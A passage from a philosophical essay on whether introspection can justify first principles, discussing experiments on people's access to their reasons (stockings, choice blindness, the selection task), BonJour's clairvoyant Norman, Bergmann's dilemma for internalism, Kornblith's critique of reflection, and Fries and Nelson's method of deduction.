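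This position is consistent and preserves a real difference between introspection and perception, but it does not help the newcomer, who is as sure that his neck is burning as he would be if it were. Someone defending a first principle could not simply borrow the theory either. It works because what justifies the belief is also what the belief is about, which is true of the belief that one finds a principle obvious but not of the belief in the principle itself.

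## Experiments on whether people know why they judged as they did

Someone who says that she accepts a conclusion because of certain evidence is claiming both that the evidence supports the conclusion and that it led her to accept it. To end a chain of reasons by introspection, she has to be right about the second claim, because she must know which reasons her belief rests on and where those reasons end. Psychologists have tested claims of the second kind by influencing people's judgments in a controlled way and then asking them what influenced those judgments.

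### Stockings and job applicants

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Wilson and Nisbett gave the shares in a fuller account a year later as 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent from left to right. Nobody mentioned position when giving their reasons. When the interviewer asked whether position could have affected the choice, virtually everyone denied it, and most seemed puzzled or worried by the question.

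In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then named the first example that came to mind in each of several categories. Students who had learned the pair "ocean–moon", for instance, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, such pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answer, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

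People also reported influences that had not affected them. Some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the corridor, and 55 per cent of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film. But their ratings were no lower than those of students who had watched without the noise.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so we cannot infer from these results how often people are wrong in ordinary life. They add that they were no better at predicting what would influence the participants than the participants were at reporting it. Their explanation is that people asked why they made a judgment consider what would plausibly cause such a judgment, rather than consulting a memory of how they made it. For example, the knit of a stocking is a plausible reason for liking it, unlike its place on a table.

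This theory allows that people are often right. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests is probably correct, but anyone could have guessed that. To find out whether he has special access to the causes of his enjoyment, one has to compare his answer with an outsider's guess. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows made this comparison in 1977. Their study matters more than the stocking experiment because it separates knowing one's own mind from having sensible beliefs about people in general.

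Researchers asked women to read a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. They varied five details between readers to measure the average effect of each: whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had excellent academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee during her interview, whether she had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how each detail had affected each rating. A separate group of observers never saw the file and were asked only how, for example, knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for that person.

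| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of readers' reports with the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were very accurate about intelligence, but the observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. On the other three ratings, the readers were no better than chance, and their mistakes resembled the observers'. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, readers denied that expecting to meet the applicant had affected how flexible they thought she was, although it had a large effect. Nisbett and Wilson conclude from the similar mistakes that both groups were relying on the same popular theories about what influences people.

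The correlations are less decisive than they look, because each rests on only five pairs of averages, one for each detail. With so few points, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so a figure of 0.14 does not establish that readers had no insight. Averages also hide differences between individuals. A reader might have known that the spilled coffee endeared the applicant to her in particular, which no observer could have guessed, and the table would not show it. Critics who reanalysed the data said that they contained clear evidence of access. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, also object to inferring a lack of access from the similarity between the two groups. The intelligence ratings illustrate the problem, since readers with perfect access and observers with a good theory would have given the same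 answers.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

Nisbett and Wilson could say what had influenced shoppers as a group, but not that any particular shopper had misreported her reasons. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect misreports by individuals. An experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the one he or she found more attractive. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table, and the participant picked it up and explained the choice. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to give the participant the photograph of the other woman.

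The researchers excluded two of the 120 participants because they saw through the trick at once. The rest noticed only 46 of 354 swaps, or 13 per cent, at the time. Including every swap that participants later claimed to have suspected, the figure was no more than 26 per cent. Participants who had unlimited time to choose did somewhat better, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. The researchers call the failure to notice a swap "choice blindness". Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84 per cent said that they would have spotted such a swap if anyone had tried it on them.

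Most participants then explained why they had preferred a face they had in fact rejected. Some of their reasons could not have influenced the original choice. One participant claimed to love blondes after choosing a dark-haired woman. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, participants cited a feature found only in the substituted face in 13 per cent of unnoticed swaps. A few people instead praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the substituted photograph, so some trace of their original reasons had survived. Most answers, such as "she has a nice face", would have fitted either photograph.

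Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, then asked whether explanations of real choices differ from explanations of swapped ones. Eighty new participants noticed 27.5 per cent of the swaps. The researchers compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 explanations of swapped ones on more than thirty measures, including hedges, pauses, laughter and patterns of wording associated with lying. The only differences they found were in the longer answers, where people explaining real choices used slightly more nouns and positive adjectives. Neither difference is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The same methods revealed more than twenty differences between men's and women's explanations, so they were sensitive enough to detect some differences.

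People may explain their real choices accurately even if they make up explanations for choices they did not make. In a commentary on Johansson and colleagues, James Moore and Patrick Haggard suggest that the same mental processes may produce both kinds of explanation. But an accurate explanation and a mistaken one can sound exactly alike even when only the accurate one comes from memory. The participants may have forgotten which face they had picked and then described, in good faith, what was attractive about the one in front of them. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues later repeated the procedure but first helped people to recall, step by step, how they had made their choice, and these participants noticed most of the swaps.

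Researchers have since found the opposite mistake as well. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, report that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted when they had reached it by an incorrect action. (Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg have also extended the swapping method to moral principles.)

### Good arguments for a choice made by matching

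Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans (1975) studied how people explain their answers to a logic problem. In Wason's selection task, a person sees four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. Suppose the visible sides are B, L, 3 and 7, and the rule is "If there is a B on one side, there is a 3 on the other." The task is to turn over only the cards that could show whether the rule is true. The right choice is B and 7, because a card with B and 7 would break the rule. Turning over the 3 is useless, since the rule allows any letter with a 3, but people commonly choose B and 3.

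Wason and Evans also used the rule "If there is a B on one side, there is *not* a 3 on the other." For this rule, B and 3 are the correct cards, and people chose them. They also justified the choice correctly, explaining that a B on the back of the 3 would prove the rule false. But although they had just described how to look for a counterexample, the same people tended to choose B and 3 again when given the first rule, and explained that they were trying to prove it true.

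A simpler explanation for both cases is that people pick the cards the rule mentions. Wason and Evans concluded that people chose cards through this matching tendency and then used a separate kind of thinking to justify their choices. Evans and Stanovich (2013) list Wason and Evans's paper among the origins of dual-process theories, which distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slower, deliberate thinking. In a follow-up experiment, the experimenters gave each group a different solution to a reasoning problem and told them it was correct. People tended to find reasons for whichever solution they had been given and were generally confident in those reasons.

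The matching explanation is inferred from patterns of choice, and the results for the second rule could have another explanation. A rule that forbids a 3 draws attention to the card that would break it, so people may reason well about that rule and badly about the other. Their explanations under the second rule would then be accurate. This account fits the follow-up less well, because the researchers chose the answers. The follow-up shows that people can readily produce reasons on demand, but not that they always produce them after choosing.

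### What the experimenters asked about

Ben Newell and David Shanks argue in a 2014 critical review that researchers ask participants the wrong question in many supposed demonstrations of unconscious influence. They say a test of awareness should be reliable, come soon after the judgment, be sensitive enough to detect whatever people know, and cover the information people actually used. The stocking experiment fails the last requirement. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers worked from left to right and held off choosing until they had seen the later pairs. If so, position affected the order in which a shopper examined the stockings, and the order affected how good each pair seemed to her. A woman who said she chose the last pair for its knit may indeed have chosen it because the knit seemed finer, though she did not know why it seemed finer.

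*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related criticism that sceptics have treated the psychological causes of a decision process as the thing to be introspected, when the proper target is the process itself, and have confused introspection with reasoning and with looking back on the past. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it does little to help someone defend a first principle. Like the shopper, she can report that the principle seems true to her. But on this view, introspection was never meant to tell her whether it seems true because she understands it or because of how her parents brought her up.

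In the 1980s, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to, or were attending to a moment ago. Someone who thinks aloud while solving a problem can therefore accurately report her steps, but if she is asked afterwards *why* she did something, she may have to infer the answer, especially if she never attended to the real influence. This fits the accurate reports in Hamilton and Sanford's study of alphabetical order. Nisbett and Wilson also allow that their studies do not rule out accurate reports in other conditions, for instance if an experimenter interrupted people in mid-thought or trained them to pay attention.

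These conditions rarely hold for first principles. Most people who believe that suffering is bad have believed it since childhood, and nobody recorded their thoughts when they came to believe it. They can think aloud about the principle now, but that may be a poor guide to what has sustained the belief for decades. But a philosopher examining a principle is more alert than a passer-by asked about stockings, and Johansson and colleagues are sure that most of their participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if the task had been to look for them. Vigilance helps people notice a visible change, such as a swapped face, but it is less clear that it would reveal the influence of their upbringing.

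### Causes and reasons

Even if people misreport the causes of their judgments as often as Nisbett and Wilson think, it does not follow that the judgments lack good reasons. The cause of a belief is whatever produced it or keeps it in place. A reason for a belief, in the sense that bears on justification, is a consideration that supports its truth. One thing can be both, as when seeing smoke leads someone to believe that there is a fire. But a juror might be convinced of a defendant's guilt by her dislike of his tattoos, and then sincerely explain that his fingerprints on the safe convinced her. She is wrong about what convinced her, but the fingerprints are still strong evidence, and another juror could properly rely on them.

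The first juror is still at fault. In Smithies's terms, she has propositional but not doxastic justification, because she did not base her verdict on the fingerprints. Her mistake about why she reached her verdict also keeps her from noticing the fault. That is one reason the philosopher Hilary Kornblith uses this research to question how much reflection can improve people's beliefs.

Wason and Evans's experiment separates causes from reasons within a single task. If matching explains the choices, people misreported the cause under both rules. Yet their argument for turning over the 3 was sound under one rule and unsound under the other, which anyone can check without knowing what went on in their heads. In the stocking experiment, it is easy to confuse misreporting a cause with lacking a good reason, because the shoppers did both. They were wrong about what had influenced them, and because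 the pairs were identical, they had no good reason to rank one above another.

This distinction protects a conclusion better than it protects a first principle. If a juror is wrong about why she reached her verdict, the other jurors can still check it against the fingerprints. Someone defending a first principle has no further evidence to offer. If she says she believes suffering is bad because she understands what suffering is and sees that it is bad, she is making a claim about what causes her belief. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be most certain of a causal explanation when there are few possible causes and one of them is salient and plausible. "Because it is obviously true" fits that description for any principle a person finds obvious, so her certainty about the explanation is weak evidence that it is correct.

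She could reply that the principle may be justified for her even if she is wrong about how she came to believe it. These experiments don't rule that out, but then her justification does not come from her introspective account of why she believes it. Learning what caused a belief can also remove or weaken its justification, and epistemologists call information that does this a *defeater*. For example, a shopper who learns about the position effect should lose confidence in her ranking, at least until she has compared the stockings again in a different order. These experiments supply a defeater for many confident accounts of why people believe what they do. To get one for the belief that suffering is bad, a critic would need evidence of what actually leads people to accept that belief, and some reason to think they would have come to accept it even if it were false.

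## The clairvoyant Norman and the demand for reflective access

People may often be wrong about why they believe things, but *externalists* hold that justification does not depend on their being right. Facts a believer is unaware of can justify her belief. According to reliabilism, the best-known externalist theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows anything about the process. On this theory, someone can be justified in holding a first principle without having an argument for it. If her moral sense is reliable, she is justified in believing that suffering is bad, whatever she finds by introspection. In *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), Laurence BonJour uses the example of a clairvoyant called Norman to argue that this makes justification too easy to get.

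### A reliable power with no evidence for it

Norman's clairvoyance is completely reliable about certain subjects under conditions that usually hold. He has no evidence for or against the possibility of clairvoyance or his having it. One day he comes to believe that the President is in New York City. He has no evidence about this either, but the belief is true and his clairvoyance produced it.

BonJour thinks that Norman's belief is plainly unjustified, and many philosophers agree. Someone who knew about Norman's clairvoyance could use his beliefs as evidence. But from Norman's own perspective it is an accident that he is right, because he cannot tell this belief from a hunch. More confidence would not help him, as Hasan (2011) observes in *Classical Foundationalism and Bergmann’s Dilemma for Internalism*. He needs some awareness of a good reason to think that the President is in New York,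 and probably of how that reason supports the belief. If Norman had read that the President was in Washington, a reliabilist could agree that he was unjustified and treat the news report as a defeater, but BonJour's example contains no such report.

BonJour explained his verdict by appeal to duty. In a passage that Smithies quotes in *Reflection On*, BonJour writes that "part of one's epistemic duty is to reflect critically upon one's beliefs". If Norman asked himself how he could know where the President is, he would find no answer, and he ought then to give up the belief. Believing that he is clairvoyant would not help, since he has no justification for that belief either.

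Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, objects that this case against externalism relies on a highly questionable conception of rationality and responsibility. The duty does seem to condemn too many people. A small child who sees a dog has never reflected on how she knows that it is there, and nothing seems wrong with her belief. But one can reject the duty and still think that Norman lacks something the child has. Many philosophers draw a more modest lesson from him, known as the access requirement. In the version that Hasan takes from Michael Bergmann, a belief is justified only if

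- (i) something contributes to its justification, such as evidence for it, and
- (ii) the believer is aware of that thing, or could become aware of it by reflection alone.

*Access internalists* accept a requirement of this kind. The believer must be aware of something that contributes to her justification, but she need not be aware of everything that does. Otherwise she would also have to be aware of her awareness, which would start a regress.

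Norman has counterparts in ethics. Suppose a reliable moral sense convinces a man that suffering is bad, while a defective one convinces his brother that suffering does not matter. When they introspect, each finds an equally firm conviction and no reason behind it. According to reliabilism, only the first brother is justified, although neither can tell whether he is the justified one. According to the access requirement, neither is justified unless he can find something besides the conviction to support it.

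### Two further beliefs

BonJour, who was then a coherentist, turned the lesson of Norman against foundationalism. His reasoning, often called the meta-justification argument, runs as follows.

1. Suppose that a belief B is foundational because it has some feature X.
2. The mere fact that B has X is not enough to justify the believer, just as the mere fact that clairvoyance produced Norman's belief is not enough to justify him.
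3. She must also be justified in believing that B has X.
4. And she must be justified in believing that beliefs with X are likely to be true.
5. B therefore depends on two other justified beliefs, so it is not foundational.

BonJour wrote about empirical beliefs, but one can apply the same steps to first principles. Take the belief that suffering is bad, and suppose the feature that is meant to justify it is that it seems obvious after careful thought. To be justified, a woman who holds this belief would need to believe that it seems obvious to her after careful thought, and that whatever seems obvious in this way is likely to be true. She can perhaps learn the first by introspection, if she is right about how carefully she has thought, but she cannot learn the generalisation that way. If she defends the generalisation by saying that it also seems obvious, she is using it to support itself.

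The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument is too strong for BonJour's purposes. If X is the feature of belonging to a coherent system, steps 2 to 4 apply to coherentism as well. Coherence would justify a person's beliefs only if she were already justified in thinking that they cohere and that coherence makes them likely to be true. It is unclear how she could establish even that they cohere, since she can't bring all her beliefs to mind at once. The same argument applies to any theory on which some feature justifies beliefs, so it cannot favour one theory of justification over another. Either nobody is justified in believing anything, or step 2 is too demanding.

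### Bergmann's dilemma

An obvious response is to require less demanding access. Bergmann argues in *A Dilemma for Internalism* and his book *Justification without Awareness* (both 2006) that no kind of access is adequate. He calls awareness *strong* if the person conceives of what she is aware of as relevant to the truth or justification of her belief, and *weak* if she does not. His dilemma resembles the Sellarsian one about acquaintance, but he aims it at internalism in general.

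Suppose the requirement is strong, and a man believes he has a headache. He must be aware of something that justifies this belief, presumably the headache, and he must think of it as relevant to whether the belief is true. A careless or groundless thought would not help him, so this thought needs justification too. He must therefore be aware of something that justifies it, and must think of *that* as relevant to whether he is correct in thinking of the headache as relevant to his belief. This further thought needs justification in the same way, so he would need an infinite series of increasingly complicated thoughts.

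Requiring only that he *could* have these thoughts does not help, because nobody is able to have infinitely many thoughts of increasing complexity. Bergmann adds in *Externalist Responses to Skepticism* that it makes no difference whether we call them judgments or mere applications of concepts. On this requirement, no belief is justified, however modest. Some internalists are willing to give up their claim to know about the external world, but this scepticism would also leave them unjustified in believing that they have a headache.

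Now suppose that the requirement is weak. Bergmann imagines a man called Jack, whose belief comes from a reliable process. Jack is aware of this process but does not think it has anything to do with his belief. From his perspective, it still seems to be an accident that he is right. If Norman's belief is unjustified for that reason, so is Jack's. But Jack satisfies the weak requirement, so it does not capture what was wrong with Norman's belief. The internalist then loses the main reason for imposing a requirement at all.

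Hasan agrees that Jack is unjustified but denies that all weak awareness is so useless. He defends Fumerton's theory, on which a person is acquainted with her thought, with the fact it is about and with the fit between them. Bergmann objects that Jack could be acquainted with all three when he thinks that he is having an experience of red, and still regard the experience as no more relevant to his belief than the mild pain in his left knee. Hasan replies that Jack may simply not have considered whether his experience is relevant. In that case he is directly aware of everything that makes his thought true, and it is hard to see what he would gain by classifying the experience as relevant. Or a clever prankster may have persuaded him that his experience is irrelevant. This opinion may act as a defeater, but only if he has some justification for it to defeat. Similarly, a witness's testimony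 supports a verdict even if it no longer does so once we add that she is a known liar.

Hasan also explains why Norman's case tempts people to require strong awareness. Norman's belief is isolated from everything else he perceives, so it is very hard to see how he could be justified without some belief about where his information comes from. It does not follow that someone with a headache needs a belief about the source of her information to be justified in believing that her head aches.

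This is a good reply for beliefs about one's own experience, provided that acquaintance with a fit can do what Fumerton says it does. It would be harder to give for a first principle. Hasan sees the appeal of the idea that people are directly aware of simple entailments, but says that this case is much more complicated. Acquaintance also does not enable a person to tell that she has it. As Bergmann points out, even BonJour and Fumerton admit that someone can think a fact is directly before her mind when it is not. Even if one brother really were acquainted with the badness of suffering, the other could be just as sure of his own acquaintance with its unimportance.

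Fales (2014), in *Turtle epistemology*, instead defends strong awareness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites him for the view that the regress is not vicious. Some endless series are harmless. If snow is white, then it is true that snow is white, and true that this is true, and so on, but snow can be white without anyone working through these truths. A defender of strong awareness would have to show that the higher levels of awareness follow just as automatically from the lowest. That looks difficult, since most people lose track of such thoughts after three or four levels.

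A third group of internalists gives up the access requirement. In *Internalism Defended*, Feldman and Conee (2001) hold that justification depends only on a person's mental states, so two people who are exactly alike mentally are justified in believing the same things. In one of their examples, a teaching assistant in logic can simply see that one sentence follows from another, while a beginner has no idea whether it does. The assistant's belief is justified because of this difference between their minds, and she does not also need a theory of what justifies what. For the simplest steps, such as from "A and B" to "A", Feldman and Conee suggest that grasping the connection may be part of understanding the premise.

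Feldman and Conee can say that Norman is unjustified because he has no evidence. But as *How Seemings Resolve Bergmann’s Dilemma for Internalism* observes, internalists who drop the access requirement seem to lose the traditional motives for internalism, including the thought that a justified belief must not be accidentally true from the believer's own perspective. Internalism without that requirement may allow a person to be justified in accepting a first principle without any argument, but it does not guarantee that she could tell by reflection that she is justified.

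### Kornblith's regress

BonJour wanted more than access. He wanted people to reflect. Hilary Kornblith attacks this demand in *On Reflection* (2012), which argues that philosophers have greatly overrated reflection. Suppose that a belief is justified only if the believer has considered it and concluded that she holds it for good reasons. A woman who believes (1) below must then also believe (2):

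1. Suffering is bad.
2. I believe (1) for good reasons.
3. I believe (2) for good reasons.

If (2) is unjustified, it cannot help to justify (1). If it is justified, it must have passed the same test, so she must also believe (3), and so on. Wherever she stops, she has not reflected on her last belief. The underlying idea, as Tweedt (2015) puts it in *Hilary Kornblith, On Reflection*, is that whatever can go wrong with a belief can also go wrong with a belief about that belief.

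The argument defeats BonJour's requirement, but Chudnoff (2015), in *On Reflection, by Hilary Kornblith*, shows that it leaves another standing. He distinguishes three things that philosophers might mean when they say that a belief must pass reflection:

- *Reflective scrutiny* is the process of checking whether one believes something for good reasons.
- *Reflective endorsement* is the state of believing, for good reasons, that one has good reason for the belief.
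- *Reflective standing* is the state of having good reason to think this, whether or not one has ever thought it.

Requiring reflective standing does not start Kornblith's regress, because a person can have that standing without forming a second belief. Someone who believes that here is a hand because she sees one may thereby already have a good reason to think that she believes it for good reasons, even if she never considers the matter. Norman seems to have no such reason, so his belief fails the requirement, which is the right result.

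It is less clear what could take the place of seeing the hand when the belief is a first principle. The natural candidate is understanding. Perhaps the woman believes that suffering is bad because she understands what suffering is. If so, she may have reflective standing. But people are poor judges of what causes their beliefs, so she could have reflective standing without being able to tell, or lack it and feel sure that she had it.

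John McDowell requires her at least to be *able* to recognise her reasons as reasons. Hofmann (2024) argues in *Rationality and Reflection* that even this is too demanding. Conscious reasoning depends on unconscious reasoning, and people often respond properly to reasons they cannot recognise as such. The requirement would also exclude small children and animals, which seem to respond to reasons without thinking about them.

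Smithies tries to keep the link with reflection while avoiding all these difficulties. He develops William Alston's suggestion that a justified belief is one that *could* survive critical reflection, whether or not anyone reflects on it. For Smithies, a belief is justified if it would survive, on its present basis, reflection by an idealised counterpart of the believer. The counterpart has the same evidence but an unlimited capacity to reflect, and reflects in an ideally rational way. A child's belief about a dog can pass this test even though the child cannot carry it out. Norman's belief fails because his counterpart would notice that he had no evidence. Kornblith's regress is not a problem, because although there is always some belief that the counterpart has not yet examined, that belief only has to be one that would survive examination.

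The account is partly circular, since it explains justified belief in terms of justified reflection. Smithies admits this but replies that the account is still informative, because it requires a person's beliefs to be capable of agreeing with justified views about those beliefs. That seems fair, but it limits how the account can be used. To defend a first principle with it, the woman would have to know that the principle would survive ideal reflection, and she can discover only whether it survives her own. If one brother says that anyone who reflected perfectly would see that suffering is bad, and the other says the reverse, we can't use the account to decide between them unless we already know which conclusion ideal reflection favours.

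### Whether reflection corrects mistakes

Kornblith's other argument is empirical, and it would matter even if no theory of justification mentioned reflection. Chudnoff sets it out in four steps.

1. Beliefs that survive reflective scrutiny are better than others only if the scrutiny makes them more reliable.
2. It makes them more reliable only if it is reliable itself.
3. It is reliable only if people can reliably identify the reasons for which they hold their beliefs.
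4. Psychology shows that they cannot.

To support the last step, Kornblith cites Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment and many others like it. He concludes that reflection often amounts to "little more than self-congratulation", because people who examine a badly formed belief tend to make up good reasons for it and end up reassured.

Critics have challenged every part of this except the second step. Perrine's *Against Kornblith Against Reflective Knowledge* disputes the first, arguing that reflection can also give people understanding and a more coherent set of beliefs. Chudnoff disputes the fourth, saying that people can scrutinise their beliefs by methods other than introspection, and that the experiments show at most that *introspection* misleads them about their reasons. Smithies adds that reflection sometimes works. People solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle better when they had to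 state a reason for each move. Deliberation also counteracted the tendency to give more to a single identifiable victim than to victims described by statistics, but people became more consistent by giving less to the identifiable victim, which not everyone will regard as a moral improvement.

The third step is the weakest. Ambardekar, in *On the Epistemic Value of Reflection*, describes a detective who suspects a butler out of racial hatred. When he asks himself whether he has good reasons, he thinks of some circumstantial evidence and is satisfied. Another detective has no better insight into why he suspects the butler, but asks instead whether the butler did it. He goes through the evidence again, realises that a businessman planted it, and changes his mind. Perrine similarly points out that a driver who knows nothing about engines can still notice an odd noise and take the car to a mechanic.

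The careful detective succeeds because he can reopen a file of evidence, which someone defending a first principle doesn't have. She can think about the principle again or compare it with her verdicts on particular cases, but both rely on what seems true to her, and the mistake she most needs to detect is one that affects how things seem.

Re-examining the evidence may not change anyone's mind, either. Kornblith points to research on confirmation bias, which suggests that people remember evidence for their beliefs better than evidence against them and scrutinize the opposing evidence more harshly. Ambardekar accepts this about people who reflect alone, but argues that it does not apply in the same way to people who reflect together. Trouche and colleagues tricked people into thinking that their own arguments were someone else's, and more than half of those who fell for the trick rejected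 the arguments. They were also more likely to reject invalid arguments than valid ones.

Groups do especially well on problems with a definite answer. For example, if five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? Most people say 100 minutes, but the answer is five. Ambardekar cites a report by the writer David McRaney that 83 per cent of people working alone get at least one of three such questions wrong, while nobody does in groups of three or more. The perfect score comes from a popular book and may be exaggerated, but groups also do far better than individuals on Wason's selection task.

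On these problems, however, someone who has seen the answer can usually prove it to the rest, because they all accept the same arithmetic and logic. Moral disagreement is often different. Ambardekar acknowledges that contrary arguments can make people more entrenched on moral and political questions. He credits decades of public debate with turning British opinion against slavery, but notes that debate in the United States ended in civil war. Abolitionists who did persuade people could often appeal to something their opponents already accepted, such as that cruelty is wrong. People who disagree about a first principle may have much less in common to appeal to.

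Even so, a defender of a first principle has good reason to consult other people, who can find ambiguities in it and cases she has overlooked. They may also tell her that it does not seem true to them. She cannot learn any of this by introspection, and once she relies on their agreement, she needs some reason to think they are not all making the same mistake.

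## Fries and Nelson on finding first principles by self-examination

Jakob Friedrich Fries (1773–1843), a German philosopher who meant to complete Immanuel Kant's work, thought that self-examination could end the regress of reasons as well as check first principles for mistakes. Kant had argued that some knowledge is *a priori*, or independent of experience. One of his main examples was the principle that every change has a cause, and he argued elaborately that people are entitled to it. According to Pulte, in *J. F. Fries’ Philosophy of Science, the New Friesian School*, Fries regarded the idea that such knowledge needs a proof as Kant's "transcendental prejudice". He proposed instead to exhibit the principles by examining inner experience.

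### Proof, demonstration and deduction

Fries recognised three ways of justifying a judgment, which Herrmann (2016), in *Jakob Friedrich Fries und die moderne Psychiatrie*, describes as follows.

- *Proof* derives a judgment from other judgments. It only makes explicit what the premises already contain, so it cannot justify the first premises.
- *Demonstration* justifies a judgment by intuition, which for Kantians means direct awareness of an object and not a hunch. One can demonstrate that a window is open by looking at it. Fries thought that geometry rests on a "pure" intuition of space.
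- *Deduction* is for principles that nobody can prove or intuit. Despite its name, it is not logical deduction. It shows, by an examination of inner experience, that human reason already possesses the principle.

Fries and Nelson start from ordinary judgments and look for the principles people take for granted in making them. In Kleinknecht and Neißer's *Leonard Nelson in der Diskussion* (1994), Reinhard Kleinknecht gives the example of someone who checks a sum by adding the figures in reverse order. She takes for granted that *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*, although she may never have put this into words. Fries thought that people rely on the principle of causality in the same way whenever they look for the cause of a noise or an illness.

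If the examination succeeds, the thinker learns from inner experience that human reason possesses the knowledge that every change has a cause. This is a fact about minds, and Fries did not infer the principle from it. He held that the knowledge itself justifies the principle, and that introspection only uncovers this knowledge, which was there before anyone looked for it. Fries also hoped to develop a theory of human reason that would explain why it must contain these principles and no others.

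### Nelson's argument against a theory of knowledge

Leonard Nelson (1882–1927), who revived Fries's philosophy in Göttingen, defended this approach in a 1911 lecture to a congress in Bologna. In *The Impossibility of the "Theory of Knowledge"*, Nelson (1912) argues that no theory can establish the validity of human knowledge as a whole, because it would need a criterion for telling real knowledge from what merely passes for it, and there can be no such criterion.

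1. The criterion either is a piece of knowledge or is not.
2. If it is, its own validity is in question along with that of all other knowledge, so it cannot settle the question.
3. If it is not, a person must still know *that* it is a criterion of truth before she can use it.
4. But this would be a piece of knowledge too, so she would have to test it by the criterion first.
5. In both cases, she must rely on the criterion before she is entitled to.

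Suppose, for example, that the criterion is obviousness. To use it, she must know that whatever is obvious is true. By her own standard, she can know this only if it is obvious. Even if it is, she can conclude from its obviousness that it is true only if she already assumes that obvious things are true. Nelson applies the same reasoning to two other candidates, the agreement of all thinkers and the usefulness of a belief.

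Nelson calls this a contradiction, which seems too strong. Floridi (1993), in *The problem of the justification of a theory of knowledge*, traces the difficulty back to Sextus Empiricus and argues that the problem is begging the question. Using a theory to justify itself need not produce a contradiction, but it cannot persuade a sceptic. Nelson's argument also applies only to attempts to certify all knowledge at once, which a mathematician is not doing when she accepts an axiom because it is obvious and takes much else for granted.

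Nelson was not a sceptic. He thought that sceptics and their opponents both wrongly assume that people may assert only what they have verified.

### Knowledge that is not a judgment

Nelson traces this mistake to the assumption that all knowledge consists of judgments. To judge that there is a sheet of paper on the table, a person combines the concepts of paper and table and asserts that something corresponds to the combination. She could have combined them without asserting anything, so the assertion needs a ground. If all knowledge were like this, every ground would need another ground.

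But Nelson also *saw* the sheet of paper in front of him. He called this perception *immediate knowledge* and held that it requires no concepts and already presents the sheet as being there. In his view, a judgment is true if it repeats immediate knowledge, and error arises when people combine concepts in a way that does not match it. Every judgment can then have a ground, and the chain of grounds can stop at immediate knowledge, which is not a judgment and needs no ground.

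The principle of causality is harder to account for, because nobody perceives that every change must have a cause, and the principle does not follow from the concept of a change. Nelson concluded that its ground is another kind of immediate knowledge, which he called "nonintuitive". This knowledge depends on no other knowledge, but people become aware of it only by reflecting on their judgments. Nelson therefore thought that first principles are obscure at first and that finding them requires a special method.

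Nelson argued by elimination that this knowledge exists. Hume had tried to explain belief in causes by the association of ideas. Nelson replied that association can explain why lightning reminds someone of thunder, but not why she expects thunder, and still less where she got the idea of a necessary connection between them. He concluded that the idea must have its own source in reason. Even if he was right, that source might not provide knowledge, since the mind might supply an idea that corresponds to nothing in the world.

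Perception may also be more complex than Nelson thought. Grete Henry, better known by her maiden name, Grete Hermann, was a mathematician who worked as Nelson's assistant and later edited his collected works. By the end of her career she had rejected immediate knowledge altogether. Henry (1973), in *The Significance of Behaviour Study for the Critique of Reason*, argues that even the most modest report of a perception locates and classifies things in ways that go beyond what the senses supply, so no basic judgment merely repeats a perception. She uses the example of a fog bank and asks what could count there as immediate knowledge beyond doubt.

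Suppose a sailor mistakes a fog bank for a coastline. If his perception already presented a coastline, his supposed immediate knowledge was false. If it presented only a grey shape, he added the coastline himself, and it is unclear how much of what he thought he saw would remain without his additions. This problem is close to the Sellarsian dilemma about acquaintance.

Kelley Ross, a present-day defender of Fries, has republished Henry's essay with a hostile commentary. He objects that Fries and Nelson never credited anyone with infallible insights. On Ross's reading, the sailor's immediate knowledge is the object in front of him, and only his judgment about it can be mistaken. This agrees with what Nelson says about error. But it means the sailor can use his immediate knowledge to correct a judgment only by making another judgment, which may also be wrong. He would be worse off with nonintuitive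 knowledge, because he could not even look again.

### The moral law

Nelson applied the method to ethics in his *Critique of Practical Reason* (1917). Leal writes in *Grete Hermann as a philosopher* that a "deduction of the moral law" was the ultimate foundation of Nelson's ethical and political work. This law requires people to preserve the equality of personal dignity. In Kleinknecht and Neißer's volume, Holger Franke explains how Nelson applied the law to conflicts of interest. A person must never act in a way that she could not consent to if the interests of everyone affected were also her own. To test an action, she imagines herself in each person's position in turn. She may still put her own interest first if she has a better reason than that it is hers.

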